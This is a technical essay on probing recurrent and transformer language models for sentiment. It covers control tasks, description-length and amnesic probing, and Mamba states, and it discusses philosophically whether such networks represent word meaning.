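Radford and colleagues write that almost all the information relevant to sentiment is in a single number. This is roughly right for IMDB in the sense that the other units add little to what this one provides. Donnelly and Roegiest are correct, however, that other units also contain this information.

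However, their deletion doesn't show that the network could track sentiment without the unit, because they removed it only from the probe's inputs, after the language model had read the text with the unit working normally. The unit can influence the other units at every step, so some of the sentiment information in those units may have come from it. To test this, a researcher would have to hold the unit at its average value while the network reads, then fit a probe to the remaining units. A sharp drop in accuracy would show that the unit is an important source of the other units' sentiment information, while unchanged accuracy would show that they compute sentiment independently of it.

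The number of units in a probe is also a poor measure of how many independent quantities the network stores. A probe that reads one sentiment estimate from 100 noisy copies uses 100 units, but the copies could all vary together along a single direction. This happens in the networks with a line attractor, where most units may change as the state moves along the line.

### A word at the end

Donnelly and Roegiest then added either "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test text, without changing its label. The table shows the effect on probes that use all the units.

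| Test texts | Probe on the final state | Probe on the average state |
|---|---|---|
| Treebank, unchanged | 91.76% | 88.03% |
| Treebank, with "Wonderful" added | 52.17% | 89.13% |
| Treebank, with "Terrible" added | 72.16% | 89.02% |
| IMDB, unchanged | 92.28% | 92.82% |
| IMDB, with one positive word added | 91.16% | 92.87% |
| IMDB, with ten positive words added | 50.30% | 89.73% |
| IMDB, with ten negative words added | 53.17% | 92.68% |

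The treebank has similar numbers of positive and negative sentences, so an accuracy of 52% after "Wonderful" is added means the probe labels nearly every sentence positive. Adding ten words has the same effect on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long as the short texts.

Predicting the next character depends mostly on what the reviewer is currently saying, so training does little to make a network preserve a balanced verdict on everything so far. Radford and colleagues had already suspected that their network focuses on the last few sentences of a long document. The GRU trained to classify Yelp reviews also gives extra weight to the last words, though padding the end of the reviews hardly changed its accuracy. Adding "Wonderful" to the Yelp reviews would be a more direct comparison.

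Averaging the states over the whole text makes the probe much less sensitive to the ending, since the added characters contribute only a small share of the average. This provides no new evidence about the network's memory, because the averaging takes place outside the network. Some change in the probe's prediction is also reasonable, since adding "Wonderful" to a complaint slightly changes the text, and a bag-of-words model would become more positive too. The bag-of-words model's accuracy on the altered texts would show how much of the drop is due to the network's emphasis on the ending.

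### Comparing a probe with word counts

A probe may succeed only because the state reflects which words the text contains. The most direct check is to train a classifier on word counts and compare its accuracy. On IMDB, the sentiment neuron's 92.30% is only slightly better than the 91.87% of a strong earlier classifier that uses counts of single words and two- and three-word phrases. On Yelp, Radford and colleagues obtained 95.22% from the full state, compared with 93.66% from a bag of words and 95.64% from a linear classifier using the 500,000 most common phrases of up to five words.

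The probe has a much larger advantage on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where it reaches 91.8% and the bag of words that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained reached 79.74%. Part of this 12-point difference may come from vocabulary rather than context, because a bag of words trained on a few thousand sentences has no useful weight for a word that they don't contain, while the network was trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. A fairer comparison would use a bag of words fitted to the star ratings of those same reviews and then tested on the treebank. Any remaining difference would be better evidence that the network uses context.

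### Comparing a probe with an untrained network

A recurrent network with random weights still mixes its inputs into a large vector, and a classifier can often extract useful information from it. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) measured how much. They gave untrained networks word vectors that another model had learned, combined the states from all steps into one vector, and trained only a logistic regression on that vector. The table compares their results with those of the network from Radford and colleagues.

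| Source of the vector | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors combined without a network | 77.3% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Untrained LSTM | 77.2% | 78.7% | 81.5% |
| Untrained echo state network | 78.1% | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| InferSent, a trained LSTM | 79.7% | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Multiplicative LSTM trained on Amazon reviews | 86.9% | 91.4% | 91.8% |

(An echo state network is a recurrent network with fixed random weights, designed so that the influence of old inputs fades. InferSent learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.)

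A probe can therefore reach about 80% accuracy on the treebank without any training of the recurrent weights. The network trained on Amazon reviews scores roughly ten points higher than the untrained LSTM. Radford and colleagues think its training data almost certainly overlaps with the customer reviews, which may explain some of its lead on them.

The comparison is also incomplete because the untrained networks started with word vectors that already contained a lot of sentiment, while the Amazon network started with bytes. The proper control for the Amazon network is a multiplicative LSTM of the same size with random weights, reading the same bytes. The 2017 paper doesn't report one. This control would probably do much worse than 80%, since a word's spelling gives little clue to its sentiment, but running it would take very little computation compared with a month of training. It would also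 help to interpret the random sets of 100 units.

### Control tasks

A powerful probe can learn a task on its own instead of revealing what the network has learned. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the probe to predict these labels from the hidden states. The labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

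They applied the test to ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, with 45 part-of-speech tags as labels. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. A probe's accuracy on the real tags can therefore be almost the same whether or not it has the capacity to memorise.

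None of their tasks involved sentiment, and the method needs some changes to work for whole reviews. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that still recommends selectivity as a check, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. But if each review gets its own random label, every probe will be at chance on new reviews, and the control will be uninformative. The random labels have to follow a rule that also applies to new texts.

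One control for a sentiment probe is to shuffle a bag-of-words model's weights among words of similar frequency, then label each review by whether its new total is above or below the median. This produces an arbitrary "sentiment" calculated in the same way as the real one. If a probe predicted it nearly as well as real sentiment, the state would be a general record of word counts from which a probe could compute many different sums. If the probe did much worse, the state would encode real sentiment more directly than other weighted sums of words. Neither result would show whether the network handles "not bad" correctly.

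To apply the original test to a probe of word valence, a researcher can randomly label each word positive or negative. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually memorise the labels of 2,000 words, so it should be tested on words it was not trained on, as with the word lists.

This check is less important for a threshold on the sentiment neuron than for most probes. The only things to fit are the cut-off and which side of it counts as positive, so the threshold can memorise almost nothing.

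Selectivity also depends on the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes' accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the model had random weights. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the state preserves word identity well, rather than that the probe is too powerful.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She needs fewer bits when the states predict the labels better.

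In the online version of this code, Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, which takes one bit per label if there are two classes. Alice and Bob then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until Bob has every label. If the probe gave a label probability p, encoding that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a probe that learns from fewer labels produces a shorter code.

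For example, sending the 6,920 labels of the treebank's training sentences without a probe takes 6,920 bits. Suppose a probe reaches 90% accuracy after 40 labels and always gives its prediction a probability of 0.9. Each later label takes 0.47 bits on average, for a total of about 3,270 bits. If a second probe stays at chance for half the data and then reaches the same 90%, the total is about 5,080 bits. The two probes have the same final accuracy, but the labels are much easier to learn from the first probe's hidden states.

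Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with the real and random part-of-speech tags. In the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the online code was much longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits), so choosing by description length would pick the real task, while choosing by accuracy would pick the random one.

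The sentiment neuron should do very well on this measure. On the treebank, the probe needs only a few hundred labels to beat all earlier systems, and on Yelp its accuracy levels off after about ten labels.

Another version of the code sends the probe along with the labels, which shows whether including the other units saves more bits than it takes to describe them. Naming one unit out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, and its threshold and direction take perhaps another 10. On 25,000 IMDB labels, raising accuracy from 92.30% to 92.88% saves about 530 bits, if the probe is equally confident in all its predictions. That is enough to describe about 25 more units in the same way, but not thousands of separate weights. By this standard, the shortest description of sentiment in the network uses one unit or a few, even though the information is also available elsewhere.

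Voita and Titov also compared trained networks with untrained ones, which needed longer codes on every task. Nobody seems to have published these comparisons for the sentiment neuron.

### Removing what the probe found

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly test whether a network uses the information a probe decodes. They remove that information from the hidden states and measure the effect on the network's own task. To remove it, they fit a linear classifier, remove the direction or directions it uses, fit another to what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

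They applied this to BERT, a transformer that predicts missing words. Removing coarse part-of-speech information, which meant removing 264 directions, lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, but removing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had no clear relationship with a property's importance for word prediction.

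A network trained to classify sentiment applies a linear classifier to its final state, so removing everything that such a classifier could use will almost certainly make the network fail at its task. The same experiment is more informative for a language model, where it could show whether the network needs sentiment to predict text. Removing the sentiment neuron alone would not be enough, because the other units contain nearly the same information.

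Removing sentiment is also harder in a recurrent network. If the researcher removes it from the hidden state only once, the network may recover it from later words or from nonlinear traces that the linear classifiers missed. The researcher has to remove it at every step, as Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did with the modifier directions in their GRU. Even if the network relies heavily on sentiment, removing it may have little effect on the average prediction error, because most characters in a review, such as the last two letters of "the", don't depend on the reviewer's attitude. It would be better to measure the error at the start of opinion words, where the network has to predict something like "great" or "awful".

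### Newer recurrent models

Recurrent language models have returned in new forms, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, but little work seems to probe their states for sentiment. Recent studies such as *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) look at transformers instead. One exception is *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026), a small study of Mamba.

Mamba updates its state by the rule

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t u_t

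and produces an output y_t = C_t h_t. Here u_t is the input to the layer, and the network computes the matrices A_t, B_t and C_t from it. The new state is therefore a linear function of the old one, with coefficients that depend on the current input. Sun and Lu used the same form to approximate a GRU, but in a Mamba layer it is exact.

Wagh and Singh froze a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters and trained a small nonlinear probe on vectors from it. With the average of the outputs, the probe reached 84.4% on the treebank's two-label task and 87.2% on IMDB. With the final state, it reached 79.0% on the treebank task. RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size, reached 87.7% on the treebank task and 90.5% on IMDB with the same kind of averaging. All the sentiment results come from a single training run.

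They say the final state collapsed, because the vectors for unrelated sentences were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the probe gave every sentence the same answer. But 79.0% on sentiment is far above the roughly 50% that a constant input would allow, so the state must still contain usable information about sentiment.

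Nearly parallel vectors can differ in important ways. We would expect a cosine of 0.9999 if every state consisted of one large shared vector plus an independent part about 1% as long. Subtracting the average state over many sentences would remove the shared vector and leave the part that varies. Wagh and Singh instead normalised each vector separately, which doesn't remove the shared vector. They also averaged the 16 numbers that Mamba keeps for each channel into one, so they never probed the full state. A linear probe on the centred, complete state would better test what Mamba remembers.

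Even the 84.4% from the outputs is only a few points above the 81.5% that Wieting and Kiela obtained from an untrained LSTM with good word vectors, and the final state does worse than that LSTM. The studies used different probes and test sentences, so small differences between their scores mean little. Without an untrained Mamba or a word-count baseline tested under the same conditions, these results can't show how much Mamba's recurrent state adds beyond the sentiment of the individual words.

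## Whether these results show that the network represents meaning

Recurrent networks trained on reviews respond differently to praise and complaint, and they carry the result forward to the end of the text. It is tempting to conclude that they have learned part of what the words mean. The argument for this conclusion has four premises:

1. A word's effect on the network lines up with the word's valence.
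2. The network stores the combined effects of the words and uses them to produce its output.
3. A network that stores and uses information about valence in this way represents valence.
4. Valence is part of what a word means.

The argument works only if "valence" means the same thing throughout. The evidence that word effects line up with valence is about association with labels, because researchers chose their test words by regression weight. But association with labels is not part of a word's meaning. If a director's name appears mostly in positive film reviews, the name predicts a positive label but doesn't express praise. The last premise holds only if "valence" means something closer to human-rated valence, and neither of the main studies compares its word scores with human ratings.

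Even human-rated valence is only sometimes part of a word's meaning. Someone who doesn't know that "delicious" is praise doesn't know the word, but someone who dislikes kittens can still understand "kitten". When valence is part of the meaning, it may be only a small part. "Delicious" and "friendly" are both praise, and a network could give them identical scores without representing the difference between food and people. At best, then, the argument shows that the network represents one aspect of the meaning of some words.

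### Reviews and single words

Suppose "delicious" moves the state one unit along the line and "bland" moves it one unit back. Once the temporary effects have faded, a review with both words leaves the state in the same place as a review with neither. So the state stores how favourable the text has been so far, not the valence of each word. The network stores what it has learned about single words in its weights, which determine how each word moves the state.

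The argument therefore mixes a claim about reviews with a claim about words, and the claim about reviews is stronger. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) contrasts representation with a look-up table, which lists an output for each input it covers. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, but a system that represents numbers and can combine them should be able to work it out. A sentiment network can't be a look-up table for reviews, because a vocabulary of 90,000 words allows more than 10^866 possible texts of 175 words, and the network is usually right about reviews that were not in its training data.

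For single words, a network with one-hot inputs is much closer to a look-up table. It has a separate column of input weights for each word and cannot process a word that has no column. But a person who knows "delicious" can work out what "undelicious" means the first time they read it.

### Criteria for representation

A system can carry information about something without representing it. According to *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), a rock conveys information just as a thermometer does, but it is natural to think only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for representation in language models and a test for each. The criteria apply to any property of a text, and Harding mentions sentiment as an example.

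- **Information:** The network's states carry information about the property. To test this, a researcher checks whether a probe can predict the property on new texts.
- **Use:** The network uses this information to perform its task. The test is to change a state so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. The output should then get worse in the expected way.
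- **Misrepresentation:** A state can be wrong about a particular text. The test is to move the state so that the probes' predictions come closer to the truth, and see whether the output improves.

Sentiment networks easily meet the information criterion. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the label of a review contains one bit of information. A classifier with an error rate of e recovers at least

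1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of it. For the GRU trained on Yelp, which has an accuracy of 95.84%, this is about 0.75 bits. For a bag of words with 93.57%, it is about 0.66 bits, so a plain running total of word weights meets the criterion too.

The use criterion is harder to apply. The test is trivial in the final state, because only the readout follows, but it is more informative halfway through a review. Suppose the first half is full of praise and the second half is neutral. Removing the stored sentiment at the midpoint should lower the final probability of "positive" from, say, 95% to about 50%. A fall to 5% would also be a worse output, but it would suggest that the intervention had added a complaint instead of removing the praise. Removing the modifier directions from the GRU came close to meeting this standard for negation and emphasis, but there is no comparable result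 for the line itself.

The possibility of error helps to determine what a state represents. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. If representing were the same as carrying information in this sense, nothing could misrepresent. Statistical information allows for error, because a state can reliably indicate sentiment in general and still be wrong about one review.

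Suppose a five-star restaurant review opens with a long complaint about the place next door, and the network labels the review negative. The hidden state is wrong if it represents the reviewer's opinion of the restaurant, but it may be exactly right if it represents the total of the words' associations.

On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. These four conditions are meant to be sufficient together, but perhaps not necessary. They don't require that the state could misrepresent the feature. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes criteria for beliefs in language models, also considers Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for its purposes.

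The Yelp GRU plausibly meets all four of Yetman's conditions, given that its accuracy hardly changes when 50 padding tokens follow each review. But it meets them whether the state is taken to represent "the reviewer's opinion" or "the total of the words' associations", since the two nearly always agree. Meeting the conditions can therefore show that the state represents something, but not what it represents.

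### Three views of what the state represents

On the sentiment view, the state represents how favourable the review is. The philosopher Nicholas Shea explains representation in terms of internal states that have exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in processes that help perform a task. He counts learning among the forces that produce such arrangements. The line fits this description well. The state's position on it correlates with reviewers' ratings, each new word updates that position, and training favoured this arrangement because it helped to predict the ratings. The sentiment view also gives a single explanation for the network's behaviour on thousands of reviews that may share few opinion words. Yetman makes a similar point with Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by many routes. An explanation that mentions the squirrel's goal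 and its sense of where things are covers every route, while a purely physical explanation has to describe each route separately.

The running-total view is that the state records only the sum of the words' associations with labels. This view is simpler and explains a great deal. The bag-of-words model with modifiers gets within about 0.2 percentage points of the GRU on Yelp, and word counts predict the shape of the hidden state for star ratings and news topics. A network would do just as well if it were trained on reviews with each word replaced by its own nonsense string.

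The two views are closer than they seem. If the words of a review are independent of each other given its label, then

log [P(positive | words)/P(negative | words)] = log [P(positive)/P(negative)] + Σ_t log [P(word t | positive)/P(word t | negative)]

Each term in the sum is one word's association with the labels, so the running total is also the best estimate of the review's sentiment. Suppose the labels are equally common, one word appears in 80 positive and 20 negative reviews, and another appears in 40 positive and 60 negative ones. Their log-odds of 1.39 and −0.41 add up to 0.98, which corresponds to a 73% probability that a review with both words is positive. A network that works by adding up associations would then also represent sentiment, because the total is useful for estimating it, just as a thermometer represents temperature by means of a liquid that expands.

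Words in real reviews are not independent, and this gives some evidence against the simplest version of the running-total view. On 40,000 Yelp test reviews, the bag of words makes about 2,570 errors and the GRU about 1,660. The GRU must therefore correctly classify at least 900 reviews for which the fitted word weights add up to the wrong sign. A defender can reply that the network adds up the associations of words in context, so that "bad" counts differently after "not". That is probably true, but if the view allows any context to change an association, it no longer rules out much.

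On the task-relative view, the state represents sentiment only in relation to the task of labelling reviews. Harding specifies the task at the outset, which avoids the question of whether a network's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. Harding also allows that there may be no fact about which of two closely correlated properties a state represents, if no intervention can change one without the other. Sentiment and total association could be inseparable in this way for many reviews, though probably not for those 900.

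Yetman objects that tying representation to a single task makes it less useful as an explanation. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not just how they make one trip. The objection matters little for a network whose only output is a sentiment label, but it matters more for a language model such as the one with the sentiment neuron, where the same unit helps classify reviews and can steer the text the model generates.

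### Four hard cases

The table shows what each view implies about four cases. The topic classifier is much like networks that Aitken and colleagues trained, while the other three cases are thought experiments.

| Case | Sentiment view | Running-total view | Task-relative view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier for sports and business news uses the same mechanism | The state represents topic | The state totals associations with topics | The state represents topic for this task |
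| A director's name appears mostly in positive reviews | The state is wrong if the name leads it to treat a complaint as praise | The state is right whenever the total is right | The state is wrong whenever it leads to the wrong label |
| Every training label is reversed | The state still represents sentiment | Every association changes sign | The state represents the reversed label |
| "Unpredictable" is bad in car reviews and good in film reviews | The word's effect should depend on the subject | The word has one fixed effect | The effect should suit the mix of reviews in the task |

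In a classifier with two topics, "football" has the same role as "delicious" in a sentiment network. All three views can accept this, since each allows the labels to determine what the line is about. But the case does show that we can't infer sentiment from the geometry alone. Also, if the original argument proved that a review classifier represents part of the meaning of "delicious", a parallel argument would prove that a news classifier represents part of the meaning of "football". That may seem plausible, because being about sport is part of what "football" means. But if matches often take place on Saturdays, the classifier will probably respond to "Saturday" too, and sport is not part of that word's meaning.

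Suppose 80% of the reviews that mention a certain director are positive. A network given only the director's name should then predict "positive" with a probability of about 80%. This is a reasonable guess about the review but a mistaken claim about the valence of the name, so the sentiment view is more plausible for reviews than for words.

Researchers could use modifiers to test this case experimentally. "Not" should reverse the sentiment of an adjective that expresses praise, but there is no reason for it to reverse that of a name. Researchers could choose adjectives and names with equal immediate scores, remove every training review in which one of them follows "not", train the network, and compare the words' barcodes for "not". If the adjectives had strongly negative barcode values and the names did not, the network would be processing opinions differently from other evidence, even in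 combinations absent from its training data, which a fixed association for each word can't explain. Similar barcodes for both groups would favour the running-total view.

Suppose we train a second network on the same reviews with the labels swapped, so that favourable reviews are labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". We start it from the first network's weights, but with the signs of w and b reversed. Since the logistic function of −z is 1 minus the logistic function of z, both networks start with the same training error. The error signal that reaches the hidden state is also the same, because the readout and the difference between prediction and label have both changed sign. If the reviews arrive in the same order, the two networks will have identical hidden states throughout training.

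Nothing in the hidden state marks one end of the line as good and the other as bad. A defender of the sentiment view can fairly answer that the correlation with reviewers' opinions determines which end is good, whatever we call the outputs. But then the network only distinguishes two kinds of review, and which kind is favourable depends on facts about the reviewers.

Harding's and Yetman's accounts differ on a variation of this case. Suppose we train the network normally and reverse the signs of w and b only afterwards. Its accuracy falls from 95.84% to 4.16%. If we then remove sentiment from its final state, accuracy rises to about 50%. Harding's use criterion requires the removal to make the output worse, so on that account the state no longer represents sentiment in relation to this task. Yetman compares a similar case to a traveller who always lines up a map's compass rose the wrong way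 round, and who reliably gets lost but still has a map. Yetman's verdict, that the state still represents sentiment, seems better here because the reversal changed neither the states nor anything that produced them.

A word's valence can depend on the subject. Suppose "unpredictable" appears in 60 positive and 40 negative film reviews, and in 10 positive and 90 negative car reviews. Its log-odds are 0.41 for films, −2.20 for cars and ln(70/130) = −0.62 for the combined data. A network with one fixed value per word would therefore count it as mildly negative even in film reviews, where it is more often positive. To do better, the network must track the subject as well as the sentiment, which requires a second direction in the hidden state that retains information over many words.

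This is easy to test in a network trained on both kinds of review. A researcher could feed it "This film" or "This car", then some neutral words, then "unpredictable", and compare the word's immediate and lasting scores between the two subjects. If the scores differed, that would refute the version of the running-total view in which each word has a fixed value, but not a version in which each subject has its own associations.

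If a network trained only on film reviews treats "unpredictable" as mild praise of a car, it has made an error under the sentiment view but has correctly summed film associations under the running-total view. Under the task-relative view, whether this is an error depends on whether someone decides that the task is still to label film reviews or now includes text about cars. This is a weakness of the task-relative view, since people often use a classifier on texts that differ from its training data.

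### Learning meaning from form

Bender and Koller made a more general objection in 2020, arguing that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. Yetman quotes their claim that a language model would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response to respond coherently to unfamiliar inputs.

The objection doesn't apply directly to a sentiment classifier, because its labels come from star ratings. A rating is a person's verdict on a real meal or film, so it weakly connects the text to something outside it. The labels on the 500,000 Yelp reviews supply at most one bit each, or about 5.6 bits per word in a 90,000-word vocabulary. That might be enough to learn roughly how positive each word is, but it is too little to learn most of a word's dictionary entry.

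Bender and Koller's argument applies better to the language model trained on Amazon reviews, since it learned from text alone. Yetman replies to the claim about memorisation with an experiment on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers withheld a quarter of the tree of possible games from training, yet 99.98% of the model's moves were legal when they tested it on the full range of games. In another experiment, a language model received sixty examples that paired colour names with numerical codes and then had to name the colours for new codes. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, and 36% when the researchers had rotated the whole colour space so that every pairing was unfamiliar. With random pairings, the figure was 13%. The model had apparently learned how colours relate to each other, which it could not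 have done by recalling individual pairs.

These results count against pure memorisation, but they don't show that a model's states refer to anything beyond text or game notation. Yetman leaves that question open. Among the other replies Harding describes, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) and Pavlick (2023) suggest that a state gets its content from its role within the system. A word's role in a sentiment network is little more than its lasting score, its temporary effects and how modifiers change them. On this theory, the network would represent very little of a word's meaning, and it would represent the same thing for any two words with matching scores.

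Mollo and Millière (2023) think that reference to the world requires a task that involves the world. Predicting a diner's verdict might qualify, because the verdict is about a real meal. But the network would do equally well if a person had invented all the reviews and ratings, as long as the statistics were the same. Its states are therefore connected to restaurants because of where the data came from, not because of anything the network does.

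### Interventions on sentiment in transformers

Studies of transformers provide much of the direct evidence missing for recurrent networks. A transformer language model can draw on its stored vectors for all the earlier words instead of compressing them into a single state. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, looked for a direction that tracks sentiment in several transformers. They fitted this direction to the vectors of adjectives in template sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and several fitting methods gave similar directions.

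They then paired positive and negative phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and exchanged only their components along this direction, in one layer of the model Pythia-1.4b. The exchange reversed 53.5% of the model's predictions, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The 53.5% figure is for a direction chosen to have the largest effect on the template sentences. A similar direction, found by clustering the adjectives, reversed only 14.8%.

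This is better evidence for the sentiment view than any result from the recurrent classifiers. The model was trained without sentiment labels, and a direction fitted to a few dozen adjectives affected how the model classified sentences from real reviews. In an earlier version of the study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), directions from the middle layers transferred best to the treebank. If the direction were just a property of the input word vectors, directions from the first layer should have transferred about as well.

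Other experiments removed a sentiment direction at every word and in every layer. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) built the direction from about 450 short passages depicting eight emotions and a neutral state. The direction is the main axis of variation among the nine averages, one for each emotion and one for the neutral state. The table gives accuracy on sentences from the treebank.

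| Model | Before | After removing the sentiment direction | Average loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b (Tigges and colleagues) | 100% | 62% | under 1 point |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Radwan) | 87.96% | 82.45% | 0.15 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Radwan) | 84.40% | 68.58% | 0.88 points |
| Qwen3-8B (Radwan) | 87.61% | 50.46% | 0.08 points |

Pythia starts at 100% because Tigges and colleagues used only sentences that it had classified correctly. On 2,000 IMDB reviews chosen the same way, accuracy fell to 57%. The models differ in how much they depend on one direction, since Qwen3-8B drops to chance while Llama keeps about 85% of its advantage over chance. The random controls have the same weakness as in the GRU experiment. Radwan uses "causal" only for the effect of removing the direction while the model runs.

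Researchers could use the same kind of exchange to run the missing test of the line in the GRU. They would process a favourable and an unfavourable review, and halfway through swap the two hidden states' components along the slowest mode.

Another finding doesn't apply to recurrent networks. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia, a transformer, collects sentiment at commas, full stops and certain nouns. Removing the sentiment direction at commas alone lowered accuracy from 100% to 82%. This is surprising because the transformer could have attended directly to the opinion words. In a recurrent network, the hidden state at every token, including commas, has to contain everything from the earlier text that the network will use later.

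In GPT-2, as in the GRU, an earlier negation changes how the network processes a later word. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 phrases such as "Don't doubt it" in GPT-2. In 96% of them, the negated word's position along the sentiment direction changed sign between the first and tenth layers. But GPT-2 revises the word's vector over several layers, while the GRU combines the word with a state that the negation has already displaced, in a single step.

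### Human ratings, story collections and choices

Valence axes in transformers also correspond to human ratings. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) compared two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of 171 emotions, and the researchers ran both models on both sets of stories. In all four combinations of model and stories, the main axis of the emotion vectors correlated with ratings from the NRC lexicon at between .72 and .83.

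These are the best values from 31 layers in one model and 40 in the other, and the correlation varied a lot between layers. In Apertus, it was near zero for the first half of the layers. In Gemma, with the stories from Apertus, it peaked early and had almost vanished by layer 18. The direction most closely related to valence also differed between story collections and between layers. Van der Ben and colleagues did not test whether changing the models' states along these directions affects the models' behaviour.

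A recurrent network with one layer applies the same function at every step, so it has no counterpart to the differences between layers. But the effect of the story collection is a reason for caution when finding a valence direction by averaging or probing hidden states, because film reviews and restaurant reviews may give different directions. The left eigenvector l₁ is less affected by this problem because it comes from the recurrent Jacobian, though the choice of texts still influences which fixed points the search finds.

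A correlation with human ratings also doesn't refute the running-total view. Hollowell fitted linear maps between the emotion vectors of different Gemma 2 models, using four fifths of the emotions. The maps usually placed each remaining emotion closest to its own vector in the other model. Maps between vectors built from the models' embedding tables did equally well, even though those vectors are essentially averages over the words in the stories, with no processing of context. Much of the shared structure may therefore come from how people use emotion words in text, rather than from a shared understanding of emotions.

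The reversed-label case left open whether a network can treat one end of a valence scale as better than the other. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) provides some evidence that language models can. Berg and Kaiser had a model write about repeated visits to two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then ran the finished text through the model again, adding a positive or negative valence vector to its internal states only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they stopped adding the vector and asked the model to choose a zone. The visible text was the same in every condition, so any difference in the model's choices between conditions could only come from stored traces of the earlier processing.

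The more positive the vector, the more the model favoured that zone. The effect was robust in five of the seven models tested. In one family of models, it was almost absent after training on general text and emerged mainly during later training on preferences between answers. Berg and Kaiser also found an effect of about the same size when the passages described another person's visit, so the model seems to have stored the valence as a fact about the zone rather than about its own state. They leave open whether any experience accompanies it.

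This result does not apply to the recurrent classifiers, because they are trained to produce correct labels, not to choose good things over bad ones. Swapping the names of the two ends of their line would not change the hidden state.
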